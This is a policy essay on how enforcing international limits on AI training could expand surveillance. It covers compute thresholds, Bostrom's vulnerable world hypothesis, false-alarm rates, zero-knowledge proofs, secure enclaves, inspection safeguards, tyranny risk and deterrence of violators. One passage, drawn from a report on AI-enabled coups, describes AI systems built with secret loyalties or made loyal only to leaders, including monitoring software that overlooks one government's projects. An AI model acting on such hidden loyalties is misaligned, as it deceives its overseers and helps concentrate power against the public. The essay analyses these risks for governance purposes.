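Mass surveillance means monitoring whole populations without suspecting anyone in particular. None of the proposed limits on AI explicitly requires it, but some could lead to it. How widely a government would have to monitor people depends mainly on how little computing power someone needs to break the limit.

### From chip factories to homes

The table lists the groups that officials might monitor, roughly in the order they would be added as the limit became stricter. The numbers for data centres, cloud customers and small clusters are upper bounds for a hypothetical world with 20 million H100-equivalents.

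| Who is monitored | Rough number | Proposal that stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI chips | A handful of companies | Buterin's off-switch |
| Data centres with at least 10,000 chips | 2,000 at most | MSADS |
| Cloud customers able to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year | 250,000 at most | MAGIC, in its first stage |
| AI researchers | Probably tens of thousands | None |
| Owners of more than 16 chips | 1.2 million at most | MIRI's draft |
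| Owners of ordinary computers | Probably more than a billion | None |

The 20 million chips could fill at most 2,000 data centres of 10,000 chips each. The true number of data centres at least that large would be lower, because some are much bigger and many chips are in smaller ones. The chips provide about 175 billion chip-hours a year, and a training run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours, so at most about 250,000 cloud customers could each complete one in a year.

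The monitoring would expand because each kind of check leaves a gap. Controls at the factory don't cover chips that have already been sold, so inspectors would have to visit data centres. A customer may break the rules even if the data centre's operator follows them, so inspectors would have to check customers too. Better methods reduce the computation a customer needs, which is why MIRI's draft also restricts researchers. Researchers can test many of those methods on eight chips, so inspectors would want to find small clusters as well. If a gaming computer became powerful enough to break the limit, the monitoring would extend to people's homes.

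Some rules would reach people's homes immediately. Miotti's 2023 treaty would ban possessing a model above its limit, and Sanders and Casar's bill would ban possessing a system with any of six listed traits. The largest open models fit on a portable drive, so police could not enforce either ban thoroughly without searching private computers. Prosecuting only the people they happened to catch would not reliably keep the models out of use.

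### Identity checks for cloud customers

A cloud company can check its customers much as a bank does. It would confirm who owns each customer, add up the chip-hours on all of that customer's accounts and report anyone approaching the limit. At a hypothetical price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost $1.4 million, so the checks would mostly affect companies and universities. If the limit fell to 10^22 FLOP, a run would cost about $14,000. As many as 25 million customers could then afford enough computing to reach the limit, including some private individuals.

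A customer could avoid attention by renting 70,000 chip-hours from each of ten companies. Regulators could respond by requiring a report at a tenth of the limit, which would cover up to 2.5 million customers, or by making the companies pool their records. Pooled records would show officials who rents a lot of computing power, but not what those customers were calculating.

Identity checks also depend on honest answers about ownership. A front company can present genuine documents and rent chips for somebody else. The American rule on rented chips has the same weakness.

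### Consumer hardware

A gaming computer a tenth as fast as an H100, running at 40% utilisation, performs about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year and would take about 800 years to reach MIRI's limit. Police have no reason to monitor such a machine today. The table shows how soon that could change if a dangerous system needs 10^26 FLOP now and the computation required falls by a factor of *g* each year.

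| *g* per year | One gaming computer could build it within a year | A limit with a 100-fold margin reaches gaming computers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | After 10 years | After 6 years |
| 16 | After 4 years | After 2.4 years |

These dates are probably too early. A home computer has too little memory to hold a large model, and some improvements in method help large training runs much more than small ones. Scher cites AI developers who say that many ideas work well in small experiments but fail at larger scale. Someone doing research in secret would eventually need more chips to find out which ideas worked, and using more chips would make them easier to detect.

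Monitoring might reach into homes sooner for running AI than for training it. Scher notes that AI systems are very easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. If a system that small could do forbidden research, a government that wanted to stop all such research would have to know what people were running on their own computers.

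MIRI's draft restricts research partly to avoid that outcome. But if the research ban failed, governments would have to choose between inspecting homes and giving up the limit.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known argument for monitoring everyone concerns dangerous technology in general. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

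He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but students would guess why and some would publish the secret. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. After a few cities had been destroyed, the government would probably resort to paid informers, raids on homes and constant digital monitoring.

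The hypothesis says that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

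- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require all states to cooperate, especially when their security is at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom calls the people in the last group the apocalyptic residual. They matter most for one of his four types of vulnerability.

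| Type | Source of the danger | What might prevent disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states gain by striking first | Strong global governance |
| 2b | Many people each gain from an act that does a little damage | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
| 0 | Responsible people use a technology without realising how dangerous it is | More caution before anyone uses it |

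He arrives at preventive policing for Type 1 vulnerabilities by ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy fails if other people can make the same discovery, and controls on materials fail if the materials are everywhere. Punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, a world of eight billion has 8,000 of them. Only a state that could watch its citizens closely enough to intervene while someone was preparing an attack would be safe.

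Bostrom illustrates this with a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device that everyone wears around the neck. It has cameras and microphones pointing in all directions, and AI interprets the recordings as they arrive. If the AI detects something suspicious, an official at a "patriot monitoring station" watches and listens, and may question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough other sensors. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people monitor the officials.

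He calculates that tags for everyone in the world would cost less than 1% of global economic output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He doesn't estimate what the system would have cost in 2019, but he thinks it might save money by preventing ordinary crime.

Bostrom does not recommend building the surveillance system. He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He argues that it gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the more probable the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason. He does not judge whether this reason outweighs the dangers, which include despots who can never be overthrown and people too frightened to say anything unusual. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored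 companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs a synthesis machine at home. Identity checks for cloud customers are a similarly narrow measure.

Deciding when to start is difficult because a worldwide monitoring system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Bostrom considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, but admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on. Requiring several independent bodies to approve its use might reduce the danger.

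His argument for the freedom tag does not apply to advanced AI as it is built today. He gives a race to develop superintelligence as an example of Type 2a, because only a few powerful actors can take part. For this type, he says, more domestic surveillance might do nothing or even worsen conflict between states. AI would come closer to Type 1 if one person could build a dangerous system at home. The threat would then extend beyond the apocalyptic residual, since someone might build such a system for profit or out of curiosity and lose control of it.

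### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making easy mass destruction more likely, and warns against relying too much on governance. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger more seriously but also describes the opposite possibility, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, people are extremely unlikely to discover anything that makes their destruction nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing.

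Nielsen points out that which world we live in depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, a virus is dangerous only if people's immune systems can't deal with it. Better vaccines and protective equipment could turn a black ball into a grey one, so they may offer an alternative to surveillance. Buterin's plan for stronger defences has the same aim. Nielsen also raises the possibility of "provably beneficial surveillance", which would have to keep most of the benefits of a liberal society.

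In his own summary, Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary if any invention let individuals destroy on a huge scale with readily available materials. A reader replying to the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* says critics exaggerate Bostrom's position, and that he claims only that such surveillance would be necessary if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. The reader is right that the claim is conditional, but Bostrom's condition is broader than that.

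In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković would rather identify dangerous technologies ("black balls") before anyone invents them. He compares Bostrom to a driver who thinks his broken-down car is hopelessly complicated because he hasn't asked a mechanic. A map showing which possible technologies lead to which others might let governments block a few dangerous routes without monitoring everyone. It could also help anyone looking for a weapon, a risk Bostrom raises about risk assessment in general. Such a map would be hard to draw for AI, since OpenAI's chief scientist says nobody could have known which abilities would appear at which perplexity scores.

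Ćirković's other objection is that surveillance could drive people to attempt the attacks it is meant to prevent. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who suffers so badly in China's Cultural Revolution that she invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, though the mechanism is plausible. If surveillance stopped half of all attempts but doubled the number of people who made one, as many attempts would succeed as before. If it stopped 99%, the number of attackers would have to grow a hundredfold to cancel out the benefit.

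Bostrom's reasoning about motives suggests that the number of fanatics may matter less than it seems to. Nobody knows whether it would take one fanatic or thousands to devastate civilisation with a future weapon, so he guesses that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5–10%. By the same logic, doubling it would not increase the risk much. This weakens both Ćirković's warning about radicalisation and his proposal to reduce the number of fanatics by opposing totalitarianism.

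The political scientists Hobson and Corry (2023) argue in *Existential security* that officials who claim to protect "humanity" may end up protecting the interests of the most powerful states. They also distinguish threats, which lead directly to harm, from risks, which concern conditions that might make harm possible. Almost anything can be a condition for some future harm, so security measures against risks tend to spread. AI restrictions could spread this way under Sobel's bill, which would let ministers restrict anything that someone could use to develop superintelligence.

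*Democratising Risk* makes the related criticism that researchers who study human extinction could recommend responses that do more harm than good, and argues that they should open their judgements to democratic scrutiny. The dangers could still be real, but both criticisms show that an estimate of how much surveillance would reduce one risk is incomplete without an estimate of the risk of tyranny, which Bostrom leaves to others.

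### False alarms

If violators were rare, most of the people flagged would be innocent, even if the software detected 99% of violators and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else. Lie detectors for researchers have the same problem.

| | People | Facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Number watched | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Violators among them | 100 | 10 |
| Violators flagged | 99 | About 10 |
| Innocent people or sites flagged | 9,999 | About 10 |
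| Chance that a flagged one is a violator | About 1% | About 50% |

An inspector who visited all 20 flagged facilities would find a violation at about half of them. A police officer who investigated all 10,098 flagged people would find 99 violators and disturb about a hundred innocent people for each one. Bostrom suggests that the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter if terrorists had destroyed several cities. The public would probably be much less willing to accept that ratio after a violation of an AI limit that had harmed nobody.

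The difference comes from how common violators are, so monitoring facilities has no advantage if only one in 10,000 breaks the rules. But officials can usually narrow down a list of facilities by size, power use and chip purchases before they start. They have much less information for narrowing down a list of a million people, most of whom own similar computers and have never done anything suspicious. A company also loses a day's work to a mistaken visit, while a person can lose her job or her reputation because of a mistaken investigation.

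A second test whose errors were independent of the first test's errors would leave 98 violators and about 100 innocent people flagged, nearly as good as the result for facilities. But the errors might not be independent. If the first test flagged a student for reading a lot about training methods, the second probably would too.

The system would also miss some violators. If each of the 100 has an independent 1% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one escapes is 63%. With ten facilities, it is about 10%. If one undetected project could cause a catastrophe, detection would have to be about 99.99% reliable to keep the chance of missing any of the 100 below 1%. That is why Bostrom asks for extremely reliable policing. But software tuned to miss almost nobody would normally produce even more false alarms.

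Under continuous monitoring, even a low error rate would lead to many false alarms. If freedom tags wrongly flagged 1% of eight billion wearers every day, they would produce 80 million false alarms a day, or more than three a year for the average person. Spending ten minutes on each alarm would require about 1.7 million officials working eight-hour shifts every day.

### AI as a tool of surveillance

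Governments have always been able to collect more information than their staff could read. Suppose each of a million people speaks and writes 20,000 words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute could read six people's words in an eight-hour day, so the government would need about 167,000 readers. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, an AI model could read everything for about $1 per person per year. If it sent 1% of the transcripts to human readers, fewer than 1,700 people could read them.

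Video would cost more to analyse, and a government would still have to pay for cameras, networks and police. But if the price of AI keeps falling to a fifth of its level each year, which is the low end of the recent range, analysis that costs $3,500 per person today would cost $140 in two years.

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) likewise concludes that AI greatly reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. It describes how governments can use the results for predictive policing, which lets them act against opponents before they do anything. AI can extend an authoritarian government's reach and make it harder to hold anyone responsible, though it does not by itself make a government authoritarian. The technology is for sale internationally, and democracies have also expanded their surveillance.

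Many AI companies already use software to look for prohibited uses in customers' questions and models' answers, and Scher thinks they could easily extend it to detect forbidden AI research. Anthropic's checks on its own AI agents show that such monitoring can require few staff, though watching one's own software is much easier than watching people who are trying to hide.

Police forces are also under pressure to adopt general-purpose AI, according to *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026). They hope it will save officers time on reports and information processing. The paper warns that the systems' outputs are hard to verify and that oversight bodies may be unable to detect failures. The productivity gains it describes are still expectations rather than results.

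Easier detection doesn't guarantee that a state will act on the results. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, cite a trial in which software identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to remove some of these bottlenecks by automating officials' decisions, which could make a state despotic. If AGI instead spread quickly to private groups, the state might become too weak to govern. A limit on AI could reduce both dangers, but a government enforcing it on ordinary computers would need much of the power that Bullock and colleagues fear.

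In *Keep the Future Human* (chapter "What happens if we build AGI on our current path?"), Aguirre lists mass surveillance among the dangers of AGI and says existing AI is already bringing many of those dangers about. He asks readers to imagine everyone being watched individually by something faster and cleverer than they are. A capability limit might prevent surveillance by such a system, but it would not remove models that can already transcribe speech, recognise faces and summarise messages.

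Under MIRI's draft, a government could use existing AI in a registered data centre to read its citizens' messages and still pass every inspection, because inspectors would look only for forbidden training and research. The ban on more efficient methods would slow the fall in the cost of this surveillance, but the ban on large training runs would free chips for running the models that governments already have.

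## Keeping the monitoring within bounds

Inspectors checking compliance with a limit on AI would collect information that other people want. Training logs contain trade secrets, and an interview with a researcher may reveal what she thinks of her government. Collecting less is the surest protection, because nobody can leak or misuse information that inspectors never collected.

### Proving a number without showing the work

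Suppose a developer says it trained a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's limit, and inspectors want to confirm this without seeing the model or the data. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a calculation is correct while revealing nothing else about it. The check would go roughly like this:

1. The developer commits to the data, the starting model and the finished model. Like a hash, a commitment exposes later changes, but it also lets the developer prove what a particular entry contains.
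2. The developer rewrites every step of training as equations.
3. Inspectors send random numbers, and the developer sends back answers that fit together only if the equations hold.
4. Inspectors check the answers. They now know how many steps there were and how large each one was, so they can multiply to get the total.

Most of these equations are long sums, which a method called sumcheck can shorten. Suppose the developer has a hidden table with 3 and 5 in the first row and 2 and 7 in the second, and claims that the total is 17. The developer sends the line 8 + *x*, which gives the first row's total at *x* = 0 and the second row's at *x* = 1. Inspectors check that 8 + 9 = 17 and pick a random *x*, say 5, where the line gives 13. The developer must then extend each column in a straight line to *x* = 5. The first column goes from 3 to 2, so it reaches −2, and the second goes from 5 to 7, so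 it reaches 15. These add up to 13, which matches the line. A similar step combines the columns into one number, which inspectors check against the commitment.

A developer who claimed a total of 18 would have to send a false line, such as 8 + 2*x*. At *x* = 5 this gives 18 instead of 13, so the developer would then have another false claim to defend. The lie would go undetected in this round only if inspectors picked *x* = 0, where the false line crosses the true one. In real proofs, inspectors choose from billions of numbers or more, and a sum of a billion terms takes only about 30 rounds. The developer also adds random masks so that answers like 8 and 9 reveal nothing.

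Inspectors can check such a proof in seconds, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion adjustable numbers, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. This kind of fine-tuning takes little compute and changes only a small add-on to the model. Pretraining changes every number in the model, so it would probably be harder to prove. Even at the same ratio, a seven-hour run on 100,000 H100s would take about 290 days to prove on the same chips.

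Developers could save most of that time by committing to every step and proving only a random sample. As with a log, a sample of 300 steps would probably expose a developer who had falsified 1% of them. Even then, the proofs for a run of 100,000 steps would take about three times as much computation as the training, but inspectors would not need the jointly trusted computers that rerunning a log requires.

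*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that reveals little more than hashes, budgets and whether the developer followed the agreed policy, which is close to what a treaty would need. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, treats proving how much computation went into a model as a longer-term goal. A proof also covers only the run that the developer declares. If the starting model came from a secret run, the computation total would be too low, so inspectors would need to require that training start from publicly chosen random numbers.

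Proving how well a finished model performs takes much less computation, because the amount doesn't depend on how long the training took. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the test text, so the developer can't train the model on that text. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing the model. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main calculations took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second.

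The score can be perplexity, so this method could remove one obstacle to the limits that OpenAI has proposed. Regulators could measure a company's model on secret text without holding a copy of the model. They would still need another way to check that the company had not committed to a deliberately weakened version.

### Secure enclaves

Confidential computing relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner can't read or change. To check that a training run stayed below 10^24 FLOP, the developer and the inspectors could agree on a program that trains the model and counts the operations. The hardware would confirm that it had loaded that program, and the inspectors would receive a signed statement that the total was below the limit.

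Enclaves are already fast enough for large models. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that enclave mode reduced performance by 10–13% when eight chips trained a model together, and by 1–3% when a well-configured system answered users' questions. They work for the company Confidential.ai, tested a single machine and did not examine whether the enclave would keep an attacker out.

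An attacker with physical access to a computer can break into its enclaves. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks that other researchers demonstrated in 2025, using a device inserted between a computer's memory and its socket. Current enclaves encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way each time, and both attacks exploit this to extract secrets. Manufacturers can't fix the flaw without changing the hardware.

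Guards at a data centre give cloud customers some assurance because they make it hard for outsiders to reach the machines. Treaty inspectors couldn't rely on those guards, who work for the data centre's owner, the party under suspicion. Inspectors would have to seal the machines and watch them with cameras. They would need to be in the building, but they could look for tampering without seeing the developer's code or data.

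### Rules for inspectors

When inspectors must look inside a building, the Chemical Weapons Convention offers a model called managed access. Before a surprise inspection, the host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also restrict chemical tests to whether banned substances are present, and have inspectors choose at random which buildings to enter. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. Governments have practised these procedures, but no state has requested a surprise inspection, so nobody has tested them on a host with something to hide.

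Managed access would work well for counting chips. If an owner had hidden undeclared equipment in 20 of 2,000 racks, inspectors who opened 200 at random would have about an 88% chance of finding some of it. It would work less well for checking what the chips were doing, because a screen that an owner covers to protect a customer may also show the evidence inspectors need.

Other rules would govern what happens to the information afterwards. Each prevents some abuses and leaves others.

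| Safeguard | Abuse it prevents | Abuse it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limits | Police use inspection records to pursue dissidents | Officials stretch the definition of the purpose |
| Separate inspectorate | Spies decide whom to inspect | Spies pose as inspectors |
| Keys shared among several bodies | One official opens confidential records alone | The bodies collude |
| Court orders | Officials search without giving a reason | Judges hear only the government's side |
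| Public reporting | A programme grows without anyone noticing | Totals hide individual injustices |

MIRI's draft deliberately gives up much of the separation between inspectors and spies. Inspectors may report only what is relevant to the agreement, and the division that collects information must protect secrets. But the draft also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, for verification efforts that build on their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues expect each country to insist on doing its own analysis. A company in a smaller country would therefore disclose its information to two foreign intelligence services.

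International inspections can be misused for spying. In 1999, *The Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military without the UN body's knowledge. The UN replaced that body with one that employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. Nuclear inspectors receive tips from intelligence services, but they keep companies' secrets confidential and can face criminal penalties for leaks. Intelligence services can therefore help inspectors without receiving all their findings in return.

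The United States and China could instead receive proofs and totals, while the raw records stayed encrypted under a key split among five bodies. Suppose the key is the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, and each body knows one point on the curve. Any three points determine the parabola, and so the key, but two leave every key equally possible. If each body has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9%. But a government that appointed three of the bodies could obtain the key through them.

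### How such rules have worked

The US National Security Agency used many of these safeguards when it collected Americans' telephone records in bulk under section 215 of the Patriot Act. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. From 2006, a special court had to renew its approval about every 90 days. Analysts could search only for numbers they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, and the agency had to delete records after five years.

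The agency broke these rules for years. In early 2009, the government told the court that the NSA had been comparing new calls with a watch list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed the suspicion test. Even a search that followed the rules could cover many people, because analysts could look at a suspect's contacts, those people's contacts, and the contacts of that second group. If everyone had 75 new contacts, a single search would bring in more than 420,000 numbers.

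The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government watchdog, gave that example in its 2014 report on the programme. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Three of its five members concluded that the programme lacked an adequate legal basis and should end. The law let the government obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, and officials had argued that everybody's calls were relevant because some might prove useful. Officials could make a similar argument under Sobel's bill, which includes a power to restrict "precursors".

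Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the problem to the public by leaking a court order in 2013, which none of the safeguards had done. Congress ended the bulk collection two years later. A monitoring programme for AI would need outsiders who could count the violations it had found and publish the number, since officials running a useless programme have little reason to admit it.

Limits on monitoring held much better under the 1987 missile treaty. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors stationed at the plant gates were not allowed inside. The inspectors left in 2001, on the date the treaty had set.

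One likely reason the inspection rules held is that the two sides had equal power over each other. If American inspectors had forced their way into the Soviet plant, Soviet inspectors in Utah could have done the same. Section 215 covered millions of people who didn't know the agency had their records and could do nothing in return. Rules in an AI treaty would probably hold between the United States and China for the same reason, but researchers and small countries would need the protection of courts and publicity.

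### If the enforcer becomes a tyranny

These safeguards assume that the enforcer can still be corrected. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considered what would happen if it no longer could be. He argued that totalitarian governments have ended partly because leaders died and their successors lost faith, and partly because people could see that life was better in other countries. A world government would have no foreign rival for people to compare it with.

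AI could remove other obstacles to permanent rule. *Stable totalitarianism* notes that totalitarian regimes have so far fallen to outside forces, internal resistance or changes in values. Surveillance could suppress resistance. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that AI systems do not die, so a regime could use them to preserve its aims for millennia. The article also warns that totalitarians could capture the institutions people create to monitor dangerous technology.

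Caplan guessed a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one remained. These are one person's guesses from before modern AI, but they show that the case for a limit depends on how likely it is to lead to a single world government. Suppose a limit would cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 5%. If it had a 2% chance of leading to a single world government, then on Caplan's figures it would add about half a percentage point to the risk of lasting tyranny. At a 20% chance, it would add about five points, which would cancel out the benefit if extinction and lasting tyranny are equally bad.

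A small group might also seize power without first creating a world government. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help them. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials, who may refuse an illegal order, with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI that other people trust. Or a few people could have sole access to the most powerful AI.

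All three dangers could arise within an enforcement body. A new director could use the software that reads researchers' files for the inspectorate to look for political opponents, whereas human inspectors might resign in protest. A secret loyalty could make the software overlook one government's projects. A body like MAGIC, which would be allowed to build AI forbidden to everyone else, would also have exclusive access to it.

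Davidson and colleagues recommend wider access to powerful systems, audits of AI for secret loyalties and rules against using AI for coups. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests designing AI to refuse to violate international agreements. According to the paper, this is probably feasible for the AI of 2024 after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for future systems. That difficulty is a reason to use older, well-understood models for monitoring, even if they miss more violations.

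Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse their agreement, but argue that a race would concentrate power more, because so few people would control the first superintelligence. They also argue that a halt would give people time to create institutions to govern it. Forethought's report supports part of this argument, because the winner of a race could have the exclusive access that the report warns about. The argument is weaker against someone who would rather have several competing developers and better defences. Governments would also have the monitoring powers from the first day of the agreement, even though superintelligence might never arrive.

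Scher and colleagues also say that governments can keep the monitoring narrow. One way to judge this is to ask what a dictator would gain by capturing the system. A register of chips and signed totals would help him find data centres but would not reveal what his citizens say. A list of researchers with notes on their interviews would be more useful to him, and Bostrom's recordings of everybody would give him nearly everything. The ban on research therefore creates a greater risk of tyranny than the limit on computing, although far fewer people would notice the ban.

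### Deciding when to stop

Governments could limit the danger by ending the monitoring when they no longer need it. MIRI's draft has no end date. The Executive Council would hold a review conference every three years and could amend the agreement only if the United States and China both agreed. Other countries could attend and make recommendations, which the council could ignore.

A sunset clause would instead end the agreement on a set date unless its members renewed it. This would make the limit very fragile. Suppose that at each three-yearly review, the United States and China each have an independent 80% chance of wanting to continue. The limit has about a 1% chance of lasting through ten reviews if both must agree to renew it, compared with about 66% if both must agree to end it.

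The drafters could avoid this choice by giving the parts of the agreement different end dates. The limit and the register of chips could continue until members agreed to lift them, while powers to interview researchers or search their computers would expire every few years unless members renewed them. If an intrusive power expired, members would lose some ability to detect violations, but the treaty would remain in force.

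Renewal is a check only if legislators know what they are renewing. Congress extended section 215 of the Patriot Act several times while the public knew nothing of the bulk collection of telephone records under it. After Snowden's leak, Congress had to vote again because the section was about to expire, and it changed the law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, also required its members to decide after 25 years how long it should continue, and they made it permanent.

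Besides progress on alignment and a jointly monitored project, Scher and colleagues suggest two conditions for lifting their limit. Researchers would have to agree that their methods worked for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Each condition is reasonable by itself, but a long list might never be fully met. If five independent conditions each had a 50% chance of being met within 20 years, the chance of meeting them all would be about 3%.

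It would also be hard to know whether the most important condition had been met. Methods that control today's AI may fail on much stronger systems, and under the limit nobody could build those systems to find out. The joint project could test the methods on gradually stronger systems, but each step would carry some of the risk the limit is meant to prevent.

The people judging whether to end the limit would have their own interests. AI companies would profit if it ended early, while inspectors would lose their jobs when it ended. The United States and China could each block its end if the limit kept a rival behind. An independent scientific panel could publish its assessment and leave the decision to governments, but many of the people qualified to sit on it would have worked for the companies.

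Some earlier moratoriums were relaxed or lifted, and one was followed by a permanent ban. Biologists relaxed their 1974 moratorium on combining DNA within about a year, and the United States lifted its 2014 pause in funding for experiments that make viruses more dangerous after three years. The pause in nuclear tests that began in 1958 broke down in 1961, but a treaty permanently banned tests in the atmosphere two years later.

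Lifting the limit too soon could be impossible to undo, whereas governments can correct keeping it too long as long as they remain free to change their minds. They should therefore lean towards waiting. But waiting means going without the medicines and other benefits that stronger AI might bring, and the monitoring could lead to lasting tyranny. Suppose building superintelligence now would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and each year of monitoring carries a 0.2% risk of lasting tyranny. If safety research removes a quarter of the remaining AI risk each year, waiting another year reduces the total risk until year 12. If research removes only a twentieth each year, waiting reduces the total risk until year 32. If research makes no progress and governments never lift the limit, the risk of tyranny reaches about 18% after a century, nearly as high as the risk of catastrophe they were trying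 to avoid.

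## Responding to violations and hold-outs

MIRI's draft sets out a series of responses for stopping a forbidden project once it is found. They begin with a formal question and can end with an air strike.

### The steps in MIRI's draft

Any member that suspects another of breaking the rules can demand an explanation. The suspect has 36 hours to acknowledge the demand and five days to answer it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues think even five might be too long for AI. If the answer doesn't resolve the suspicion, the Executive Council can order a surprise inspection. If the council then finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which include sabotage and military force.

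| Step | Who can use it | How fast it works | Against whom it is credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any member | Five days | Members that made a mistake or want to back down quietly |
| Surprise inspection | Any member can ask, but the US and China must both agree | Access within 24 hours of the decision | Members other than the US and China |
| Sanctions | The council can call for them, and states can impose their own | Months or years | States that depend on foreign trade or chips |
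| Sabotage | Any member with the skill | Hours if the attackers have prepared, otherwise months | Anyone whose computers or suppliers the attackers can reach |
| Force | Any member with the weapons | Hours or days | States without nuclear weapons |

The draft sets deadlines only for consultation and inspections. The other times are rough judgements, and so is the last column.

Because the council decides by consensus, it can't find the United States or China guilty unless that country votes against itself. The inspected country must also approve the individual inspectors. Article XII avoids these vetoes by letting any member act alone if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the limits. The draft assumes that any unauthorised training run above its limits is meant to build superintelligence, so a member could in principle act against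 a company that trained an oversized translation model.

A member acting alone is allowed to hack into computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Its response must be proportionate, and except in an emergency it must try measures such as sanctions first. It may not annex territory or try to overthrow a government, and it must publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping. Other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but if the United States or China carried it out, that country could veto any verdict against itself.

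A hold-out has made no such promise and could retaliate. The draft justifies attacking one by citing the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run would be hard to describe as an armed attack.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a government would gain *G* if its secret project succeeded and lose *S* if others caught it, and the chance that they catch it is *p*. On average, cheating pays when

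(1 − *p*)*G* > *pS*

so enforcers can deter it only if *p* > *G*/(*G* + *S*). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, they need at least a 67% chance of catching it.

Enforcers would have several sources of information, such as satellites, sales records and informers. If five sources each independently detect 30% of violations, together they detect 83% (1 − 0.7^5), which is enough.

But a government that carefully hides from one source will probably hide from the others too. Suppose half of violators are careless, and each source catches 50% of them, while the other half are careful, and each source catches only 10%. Each source still detects 30% of violations overall. Together, the five sources catch 97% of careless violators and 41% of careful ones. The average is 69%, just above the 67% that deterrence requires, but a careful government faces only a 41% risk, so it still gains by cheating.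 The sources may also depend on one another. If analysts examine a satellite image only because an informer told them where to look, they don't have two independent chances of finding the site.

A decisive lead in AI would make the gain much larger. If *G* is 100 instead of 10, enforcers need to catch 95% of violators. If they can catch only 83%, the loss has to be at least 20, four times as much as before. Ordinary sanctions are unlikely to impose a loss that large. North Korea has endured sanctions for years to keep its nuclear weapons, which are worth far less than a permanent advantage over every other country.

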